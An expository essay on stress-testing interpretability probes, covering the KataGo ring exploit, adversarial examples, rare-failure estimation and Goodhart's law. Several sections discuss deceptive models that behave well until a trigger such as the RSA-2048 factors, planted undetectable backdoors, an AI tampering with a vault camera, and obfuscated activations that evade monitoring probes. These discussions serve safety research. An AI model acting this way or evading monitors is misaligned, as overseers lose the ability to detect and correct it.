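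Armstrong's toy example shows that there can be many ways to extend a concept. Each image contains one handwritten digit above another, and the two digits always match in the labelled data. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of either zero in an image of two zeros. The distinction between top and bottom becomes useful if the classifier then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, while other features matter if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match.

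Armstrong's group built a benchmark in which a system detects when features that normally occur together no longer do, and proposes several ways to extend the concept for a person to choose from. An adversarial search can supply the inputs, because it looks for cases where such features occur separately. Cases that the concept doesn't settle shouldn't count as probe errors, but they are useful questions for the probe's builders.

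People can extend a concept well even when its original users would have objected. Armstrong's example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which contradicted what the phrase's writers intended but developed fairly directly through later moral thought. He doesn't believe that a true essence of human values guarantees a right answer, and he thinks how well extrapolation works is largely an experimental question. A panel of careful people may therefore disagree today about a case that later generations find obvious.

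### From a group of counterexamples to a general claim

One counterexample shows that a probe can fail, but doesn't show what the probe tracks. To make a claim about what it tracks, an investigator has to identify a property that the counterexamples share, use it to predict new failures, and check those predictions.

To find out whether a feature is linked to a probe's errors, an investigator first has to compare the counterexamples with the inputs that the probe classified correctly. Suppose a search finds 40 false positives for a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, and 30 of them contain legal terms. If 75% of all the conversations in the search contained legal terms, this is little evidence that the probe's errors are linked to those terms.

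Suppose only 20% of those contained legal terms. The investigator could then write 50 new low-stakes conversations with legal terms, and a copy of each that says the same thing in plain words. If the probe fires on 30 of the originals and 5 of the copies, the result supports the claim that legal terms make it fire. If it fires on 12 and 10, the legal terms probably weren't the cause. If the claim is right, the probe should also miss some serious conversations in plain language, so the investigator should test those too. The new cases shouldn't be ones that a search selected for fooling the probe, because those would fail more often whatever the explanation.

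A property can explain some failures but not others, as instruction-following did in the study by von Klinski and colleagues. A claim about what a probe tracks should therefore specify the model and the kind of input tested.

### The exploit that beats superhuman Go programs

The best-known case of this kind comes from the board game Go and involves a model's own judgement rather than a probe. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

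In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and it learned only from games against a fixed copy. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, it found another, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best human players.

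Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It defeats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically predicts its own victory with over 99% confidence for most of the game and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

The shared property was therefore a large ring, and predictions based on it succeeded. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. The adversary loses to amateurs and had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are very high rates for such a weak player.

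Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts. This suggests that the fault lies there. Changing those parts directly and seeing whether KataGo then evaluates the ring correctly, as in the test described earlier, would provide stronger evidence.

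The cause of the fault was harder to confirm than the pattern. KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, had learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. To test whether the architecture caused the fault, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly. A new version of the adversary beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing a ring. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely remaining cause.

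They also found that additional training didn't teach the programs the general concept. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, but a new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when that version searched 65,536 positions per move. In another experiment, a program went through nine rounds of training against successive adversaries. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, then beat it in 81% of games, but in only 4% when the program searched more deeply. The winning positions differed mainly in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs had to learn them separately.

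KataGo plays as if the doomed ring of stones were safe, which is good evidence that its concept of a safe group is wrong. Even a perfect probe for "KataGo considers this group safe" would fire on the ring, so refitting the probe couldn't help.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Image classifiers make mistakes that seem even less human. An imperceptible change to a photograph may lead a network to call a bird a bicycle. Other networks often make the same mistake, which suggests that it isn't just an accident of one network's training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, remarks that two hastily written programs would be unlikely to contain the same bug.

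Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks fooled by adversarial examples are responding to real patterns. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well, but people can't recognise them and small changes can destroy them. The researchers call these non-robust features. Different networks learn the same features because they occur in the data, which explains why a change that fools one network also fools others.

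In one experiment, researchers trained a new network only on altered photographs, each labeled with the class that the alteration was meant to make an older network predict. For example, a photograph of a bird, altered so that the older network would classify it as a bicycle, was labeled "bicycle". To a person, nearly every label would be wrong. Yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about what distinguishes bicycles from birds.

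The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features if they could see them. If so, the networks may have detected something that people missed. For a probe, the question is whether the builder would accept such a feature as part of the concept. A pattern that perfectly predicts honest statements in a dataset could still be useless as a definition of honesty. The builder would also struggle to write a confounder test for a correlate that nobody can name.

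Some of these features may be more closely related to human concepts than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that are accidents of a dataset from small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with meaningful ones. Only the accidental patterns are clearly unrelated to human concepts.

Other adversarial examples may be bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) defines "adversarial bugs" as examples that exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than directly using non-robust features. An investigator can look for this difference in a probe by refitting it on different examples and fitting a similar probe to another model. A counterexample that fools only one of these probes is more likely to be a bug. If it fools all of them, the probes probably have something in common, but this need not be a feature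 of the data.

One alternative is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have entries. The concepts' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so each concept slightly affects the scores of others. Suppose that a probe reads the right direction, which has an overlap of 0.05 or −0.05 with each of 1,000 other directions. An ordinary text might activate 20 of those concepts with a strength of 1, and their effects would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. A search could find a text that activates 60 concepts whose effects are all positive, which would add 3 to the score even though the intended concept is absent. This would be a case of abnormal activation, since ordinary concepts would be active in an unusual combination.

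Experiments support superposition as one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that superposition was enough to make small artificial networks vulnerable, and that the best attacks matched those predicted from the overlaps between features. Networks trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps, which offers another explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) showed in small networks that changing superposition changes robustness and vice versa. The experiment on ResNet18, a standard image network, tested only whether robustness affects superposition, because there was no way to control superposition directly.

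A third explanation is that a network learns a boundary that is only nearly right. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points. But errors still existed, because its boundary was an ellipsoid that crossed one sphere or the other in most directions. A person would need far fewer examples to notice that only the distance from the centre matters.

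### Whether adversarial examples count against natural abstractions

If adversarial examples arise because networks share predictive patterns that people can't see, this supports the claim in Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis that different learners converge, but undermines the claim that they converge on human concepts. If superposition is the cause, a network might have exactly the human concepts but store them so that they interfere with each other. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence about whether networks share human concepts.

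Evidence from human vision is somewhat more encouraging. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist small changes, then searched for larger changes that would still fool them. These changes also altered what people saw in the images, at least when people viewed them for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes measured up to 30, while two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people, so the classifiers had evidently become more like human vision.

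The essay treats this as evidence that better training may remove most adversarial examples. In 2018, Christiano guessed that a large enough network with enough data could become robust this way, while Yudkowsky expected that a powerful search would still find "weird squiggles". A commenter on the essay argues that such training treats symptoms, because it teaches a network to ignore particular features rather than to handle contradictory evidence. The Go experiments support this criticism in one domain, since the programs kept failing on new versions of a pattern they had trained on.

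Go is also a harder case for the hypothesis because its rules are simple and "liberty" has an exact definition, so one might expect this concept to be natural if any is. In online discussions of the exploit, critics argued that KataGo had instead learned a very close approximation of the concept, which matches it in almost all normal play but fails on rings.

One proposed explanation is that KataGo counts a group's liberties by moving from stone to stone, adding up the empty points and never stepping straight back. If no empty point touches two stones, this works for any group shaped like a line or a branching tree. On a ring, it returns to its starting point and counts the same liberties again. A ring with two liberties would seem to have four after two laps, and so look safer than it is. The correct method is slightly more complicated because it has to keep track of which stones it has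 already visited. Large rings are rare, so ordinary games provide little reason to learn it. This explanation is only a guess, and the transformer experiment didn't rule it out, because a transformer could learn the same shortcut.

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, learners favor certain concepts over slightly different ones. If a corrupted version of "liberty" is as easy to learn as the real one, nothing leads a learner to favor the real one. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that natural abstractions exist but are hard to find, and that a better system would have learned the right one. But "natural" was supposed to mean easy to find.

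The significance of a failure like KataGo's depends on which learners the hypothesis covers. The post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two systems will share concepts only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With so many conditions, it says, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike. A defender replied in the comments that only the environment has to be mostly the same. On this view, a system with different senses just needs greater abilities before it converges, as people eventually formed concepts of radio waves and infrared light. Goals and constraints can also differ, as long as they reward fairly general abilities and the system acquires those abilities.

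KataGo's ability is extraordinary but not general, so by this standard its failure is weak evidence. Defenders can also blame the training environment, because self-play produces few large rings. That explanation is less convincing for the later programs, which trained on many rings and still didn't learn the general concept.

The same defender, however, also predicted that there should be a discrete set of natural concepts and that weaker systems, including narrow ones, should use some of these rather than slightly altered versions. If KataGo's concept of safety is an arbitrary distortion of the right one, it contradicts this prediction. But if KataGo counts liberties without tracking which points it has already visited, its concept is a different, simple one that happens to agree with the human concept on most boards.

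*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a review of the evidence, credits John Maxwell with a distinction that is important in that case. The unique version of the hypothesis holds that people and AI systems will converge on a single abstraction. The useful version holds only that there are few enough good abstractions for an AI system to have a fair chance of finding the human ones if it considers many. A second simple way to count liberties is a problem for the unique version but not for the useful one. It would still be a problem for anyone who has to identify the right concept, because the two ways of counting differ only when stones form a ring.

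## What a search that finds nothing leaves open

Ordinary games gave little sign that KataGo misjudged large rings of stones. Tests of a probe can also find no errors when serious ones remain. How much confidence such a result justifies depends first on how the investigator chose the test cases.

### What random tests can bound

Suppose an investigator draws 3,000 inputs independently at random from the same source that the probe will face in use, and a judge finds that the probe is right about all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.001 and lower for any higher rate. So, with 95% confidence, the probe fails on at most about 0.1% of such inputs. In general, n draws without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n.

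For a planning process that considers a million candidate plans, this bound still allows 1,000 plans that the probe gets wrong. Lowering the bound to one plan in a million would take three million draws. At one minute per draw, a person would need 50,000 hours to judge them, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, considers a related question in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*: how likely is at least one failure in use after a system has passed all its tests? He assumes that before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the system passes n tests and then faces m new cases, the chance of at least one failure among them is

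m / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 30 cases, 50% over the next 3,000 and 99.7% over the next million. The starting assumption is pessimistic for a probe that already has a good record. Still, someone who can't accept even one failure needs far more tests than there will be cases in use. Hubinger adds that the guarantee improves considerably if harm requires several failures rather than one.

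Both calculations assume that the later cases come from the same distribution as the tests. That assumption is reasonable for a monitor on steady traffic but poor for a planning process that selects plans because the probe scores them highly.

### Why adversarial search gives no such bound

In an adversarial search, the investigator chooses inputs that seem likely to make the probe fail, so 3,000 unsuccessful attempts don't put an upper limit on how often it fails in use. If all 3,000 attempts against a deception probe are variations on financial fraud, the search will miss every error about medical advice, however common those errors are. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the space of inputs is too large to search exhaustively.

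A failed search does support one statistical claim, an upper bound on the chance that another run of the same search would succeed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, suggests in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treating a team of testers as a random process that produces inputs, and estimating how often that process succeeds. If 100 independent runs of the same search all find nothing, then with 95% confidence a further run has at most about a 3% chance of finding something. This helps in deciding whether to run the search again. But the bound applies only to that search, and a user or a planning process may look in other places or look harder.

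Random tests and adversarial searches complement each other. A random test of 3,000 inputs will almost certainly miss a failure that affects one input in ten million, but a good search may find it in an afternoon.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a failure doesn't occur in 10,000 draws, its rate could be one in a million or one in a trillion. Low-probability estimation is meant to distinguish such rates without drawing trillions of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches.

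Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur in ordinary traffic, which a plain search can't do because it gives only examples. It uses a search that finds failures often, then corrects for how unusual the search's inputs are. For example, suppose the search produces each failing prompt 10,000 times as often as ordinary traffic does. If 20% of its prompts fail, the rate in ordinary traffic is 0.2/10,000, or 2 in 100,000. In practice each prompt has its own ratio, which the investigator has to be able to calculate. Wu and Hilton adapted GCG, the token-swapping search, for importance sampling. If the search finds no failing input, the estimate is zero.

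Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a failure without needing a failing input. It fits a probability distribution to the activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would cause the failure. For example, if a probe's scores followed a normal distribution with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold of 0 would be five standard deviations above the mean, and about 3 inputs in 10 million would exceed it. A more refined version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

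Wu and Hilton tested these methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular unlikely token as its top prediction for the next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. A method based on a normal distribution, much like the calculation above, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

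A later comparison by Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, complicates this ranking. They report that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Their own method replaces one very rare event with a chain of less rare ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to the event, generates new ones around them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If 10% pass at each of seven stages, the estimate is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

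In their tests, the chain method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily. Someone who wants to use a probe's direction as a goal might prefer the method that tends to overestimate. However, the chain method depends on how well its model of typical activations fits the real ones. The evidence also all comes from very small networks and single tokens.

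Applying these methods to a probe also requires a precise definition of failure, because the rate at which a probe fires includes the cases where it fires correctly. Wu and Hilton note that one can define an informal property by another model's answer, such as whether GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked if some code has bugs. A judge model could define disagreement with the probe in the same way, but the judge's errors would then affect the estimate.

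### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of rare failures from queries that come close to causing them. They had a language model write queries meant to elicit harmful information, such as how to make a dangerous chemical. For each query, they measured the probability that the tested model would give a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest ones grew in a regular way as the number of queries increased.

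Let p be the probability level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n, so they fitted a line to the ten most dangerous queries and extended it. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻². The exponent halves when n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻¹, or 10%, for one query in 10,000, and 10^−0.5, or about 32%, for one in 100,000.

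When the risk among 90,000 queries was forecast from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the single most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The line used to forecast the risk depends on just ten queries, so a slightly different test set can change the forecast noticeably.

An investigator could try something similar with a probe by recording its highest scores on inputs that the judge labels as lacking the concept, then extrapolating to a larger number of inputs. The probe's scores may not follow the same kind of line, so the investigator would need to test this on a large set first. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. It relies on near misses, so a failure triggered by one specific input would not affect the forecast if no similar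 input raised the score even slightly.

A model can reply to the same prompt in many ways, so a monitor that reads the replies has another source of rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, criticises safety evaluations for concentrating on which inputs cause harm and neglecting rare outputs. A probe that works on a prompt's usual reply may fail on one the model gives once in a million times.

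### Triggers that nobody can construct

Christiano gave an example of a failure that testers could not trigger even if they suspected it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that cryptographers published as a challenge. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the two factors, and then behaves badly. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but nobody knows how to find the factors in a feasible time. An adversarial search would have to find them to expose the failure. The model could still fail later, if someone publishes the factors and they appear in its input.

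Such a trigger is very unlikely to arise by accident. Hubinger discusses it as a strategy for a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training and testing to pursue other aims later. More ordinary triggers could serve the same purpose. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can put a false date in a prompt, but they can't supply the real news of 2032. If a trigger also changes how the model computes its answers, a probe that was accurate on every earlier input might become inaccurate.

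The probability of an event can be easy to estimate even when producing the event is infeasible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but because the outputs look random, the probability of any particular one is about 1 in 2^256. The same reasoning helps little in estimating how often a model will receive the factors of RSA-2048 as input. A random string of the right length would be one of the factors about once in 10^308 tries, but the chance that they appear in real use depends on the progress of mathematicians and computer engineers. ARC accepts that its methods would miss a failure triggered by a particular input that the model predicts but the testers can't construct. To catch it, the estimate would have to include any information the model has about its future inputs.

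### Undetectable backdoors

A malicious trainer can also plant failures that no efficient test will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove this for classifiers. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier shows normal accuracy in the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount requested.

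One of their constructions works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The altered classifier contains such a check and behaves exactly like the original unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist, but nobody has proved it. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't disguise it.

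In another construction, no efficient method can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features, where the trainer tampers only with the random numbers that determine those features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A version for a different type of network assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

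The networks in this proof resemble probes in that the last step is to fit a linear classifier to the hidden layer. The backdoor works with any method of fitting that classifier. In a network of this kind, a builder could therefore fit a linear probe honestly and still end up with a classifier that someone else controls.

Goldwasser and colleagues don't show that honest training ever produces failures of this kind. Their construction that withstands inspection doesn't cover networks that are trained for many rounds after their random start, as language models are, and they leave that case open. To guard against a planted backdoor, a client can supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the results removes backdoors that rely on changes smaller than the noise, but it makes the classifier less accurate.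 Further training is less dependable because a trainer can build the signature version of the backdoor to survive it.

The theorem is a fairly remote concern for developers who test a probe on a model they trained themselves. But for anyone who uses weights from a party they don't trust, a search that finds no backdoor is no evidence that none exists. Goldwasser and colleagues add that no efficient test could distinguish a classifier with no adversarial examples from one where every input has one nearby.

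### Searching over descriptions instead of inputs

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to deal with triggers like RSA-2048, and Hubinger developed it in detail. The adversary only has to describe an input that would cause the failure, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing it. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave badly on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if so.

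Christiano set two conditions for the descriptions, which he called pseudo-inputs. First, it must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them. Second, if the model would behave badly on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one of those easily. A description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" breaks the first condition because it already includes the bad behaviour that the overseer is supposed to check for.

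Hubinger handles this by weighting each description α by how likely it is to apply in use. The risk is then approximately the largest value of

P(α applies) × P(bad behaviour, given α)

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in an input, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The product is 0.009. For a description that fits 5% of inputs but has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaviour, the product is 0.00000005, so the adversary should report the RSA-2048 trigger.

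Estimating the 90% is the hard part, because nobody can run the model on an input that contains the factors. The overseer would have to work out from the model's internals that the model is checking for them. Hubinger's overseer is an enhanced version of the model itself, possibly with people involved, so it should know about any distinction the model can make. But if the model is deceptive, the overseer may be too, and even an honest overseer needs interpretability tools that a deceptive model can't fool. The adversary also has to come up with the right description.

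A simpler relaxation is to search over activations, as in latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues studied. The adversary changes the model's activations instead of its input. When used to test a linear probe, this search violates Christiano's first condition unless it is limited to activations that real inputs can produce, because for any linear probe, some shift in the activations will flip its output.

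ARC hopes that low-probability estimation can provide the relaxation. This means following the distribution of activations from layer to layer and calculating how likely a catastrophic output is, without finding an input that produces it. In one illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. The probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, but 1/100 if they always occur together. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well the method models the relationships between the features.

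Those relationships are easy to lose. ARC's example is a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers match, so the output is always 1. A method that analyzes one layer at a time misses the connection between the answers. It treats them as independent and estimates a 50% chance that the output is 1. ARC considers this layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly as an illustration.

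Accurate estimates for every possible network are probably infeasible, since the general problem is at least as hard as many problems with no known efficient method. ARC hopes that a rough estimate will be enough to distinguish a model that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm from a harmless one, because the first should have a much higher probability of causing harm. Up to 2024, ARC's methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments. Hilton still argued a year later that examining a model's internals is more promising than only observing its behaviour.

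### Failures that no judge can recognise

Every method so far needs a judge that would recognise a failure. A better judge can correct mistakes on cases that people can assess, but for some cases there may be no judge that could recognise the failure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond and is run by an AI system. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

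To predict the video correctly, the model has to know in some sense that the diamond is gone. The proposal is to train a reporter, an addition to the model that uses its internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A probe for "the diamond is present" would be a very simple reporter. People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, but two quite different reporters would do equally well:

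| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter of what the model knows | Reporter of what a person would believe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Swap that nobody can detect | Diamond | Absent | Present | Present |

Training and testing on the first two kinds of case can't distinguish the reporters. In the last row, an adversarial search would find a disagreement but count it against the correct reporter. If the training labels also contain human mistakes, the reporter of human beliefs has an advantage because it reproduces them. The plastic strawberry raised the same problem, except that in that case somebody knew it was plastic.

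One of several ways Christiano and colleagues consider to get better labels is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool another, and then label the result. Suppose people could discover 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers. A reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses answers correctly, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

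AI assistants could help people learn that physics, but a network may learn to predict something with much less computation than it takes anyone to learn to explain it. For example, a future system that could explain each protein fold to people might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the folds. People could instead adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the video, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they couldn't use it to answer the question.

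These arguments are about worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they don't claim that such failures are common. A linear probe may also be too simple to work out what a person would believe. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may already represent what a person would believe, and a linear probe could then read that as easily as the truth.

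ARC suggests that low-probability estimation might help here too. Even skilled tampering with the camera might be noticed one time in a trillion. If developers could estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the model to reduce it, they might also discourage tampering that nobody detects. This requires the judge to have some chance of noticing. If the model can tamper in a way the judge can never notice, the estimate is zero whether or not it does.

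### A result for one set of weights

A search tests a probe on a particular model, and further training can make the result obsolete. Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments showed this when the truth direction moved. After updating a model, a developer should therefore repeat the old tests and search again, as they would after repairing a probe.

If the new search finds a failure, saved copies of the model can help locate when in training it began. Hubinger suggests a binary search, which tests the copy from halfway through training, then the copy from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 1,000 saved copies, this takes about ten tests, provided the failure persists once it appears. The developer can then retrain from the last copy without the failure.

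A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence if someone is trying to evade the monitor. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that attackers can make activations look harmless to a probe while the harmful behaviour persists, though some probe designs resisted this better than others.

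## Whether a concept used as a goal must survive worst-case search

A monitor can be useful even if it makes rare mistakes that no test has found. Many alignment researchers argue that a concept used as a goal must instead withstand the strongest possible search for inputs where it fails. Others reply that only a badly designed agent would need a concept that robust.

### The planner as an adversary

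The argument for the higher standard has four premises:

- The planner compares plans by the probe's score and picks the highest.
- The probe scores some plans much too highly.
- The planner considers more plans than the testers did, including stranger ones.
- Some of the overrated plans score higher than every plan that really fits the intended concept.

If all four are true, the planner picks a plan that the probe misclassifies. The planner has run a search for false positives, but nobody checks the result before the agent acts on it.

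Some agents do choose plans this way. For example, an agent may use one network to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results, then run a tree search for the actions with the highest score. If the scoring network overrates some odd situation, the search will tend to find ways of bringing it about, even if the agent has no malice. Similarly, if the players of a home-made role-playing game discover that bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion cause an enormous explosion, they will use it on every enemy and ruin the long battles the designer had planned.

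Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a reason to expect large errors. If an objective leaves out variables that people care about, an optimiser will often push those variables to extreme values to gain a little more of what the objective includes. A commenter on the 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a formal version by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In their model, people value several things, each of which uses up some of a limited resource. An optimiser whose objective includes only some of these things sacrifices the rest. The commenter objects that the model rules out improvements that use no resources, such as sleeping in one's bed instead of on the floor.

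The most doubtful premise is that overrated plans score higher than all the good ones. In the truth-and-likelihood example, the highest-scoring statement was both true and likely, so a perfect maximiser would have made no mistake. Whether the top scores come from real value or from error depends on how the two are distributed.

### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines a simple case in which the score M is the sum of the true value V and an error E that is independent of V:

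M = V + E

Suppose that V and E are both standard normal. Among plans with M = t, the average V is t/2, because V and E add up to t and contribute equally on average. If the error's standard deviation is three times as large, the average V is only t/10. Selection is then less efficient, but plans with higher scores still have more value on average.

This works because extreme values of a normal variable are rare. The probability density of a pair (V, E) is proportional to e^(−(V² + E²)/2). A plan can reach M = 10 with V = 5 and E = 5 or with V = 0 and E = 10, and the first is about 72 billion times as likely.

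Suppose the error instead has a heavier tail, with a density that falls only as 1/E⁴ for large errors. Reaching M = 10 entirely through error is then about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. The average V is about 0.4 at M = 10 and 0.04 at M = 100, compared with 5 and 50 for normal errors. Harder selection now produces less value, and as M grows, the average V approaches that of plans chosen at random. The essay calls this "catastrophic Goodhart".

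The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* compares its use of "catastrophic" to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely but doesn't become much worse than random. If the error is independent of the true value V, selecting for a high score can't make the average V worse than a random choice would, but it can if the error depends on V.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions. As t grows, the average V among plans with M ≥ t returns to its overall average if:

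- V and E are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential. This means that, for two independent errors E₁ and E₂, the ratio P(E₁ + E₂ > x)/P(E > x) approaches 2 as x grows. When the sum is very large, one of the two errors is then almost always responsible.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than E: for some p > 1, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(E > t) approaches 0.

They also prove an opposite result, that the average V grows without limit if V and E are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper bound, and P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) approaches 0 as t grows. Normal errors meet the last condition. An exponential error with a mean of 1 meets the conditions of neither theorem, because the ratio stays at about 0.37. With this error and a standard normal V, stronger selection raises the average V towards 1 but no further.

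Developers often try to limit such failures by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P and Q are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an output x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the original but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

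For example, suppose the original model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of outputs adds more than 10 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Producing scores above a million in one output in 100,000 also adds more than 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

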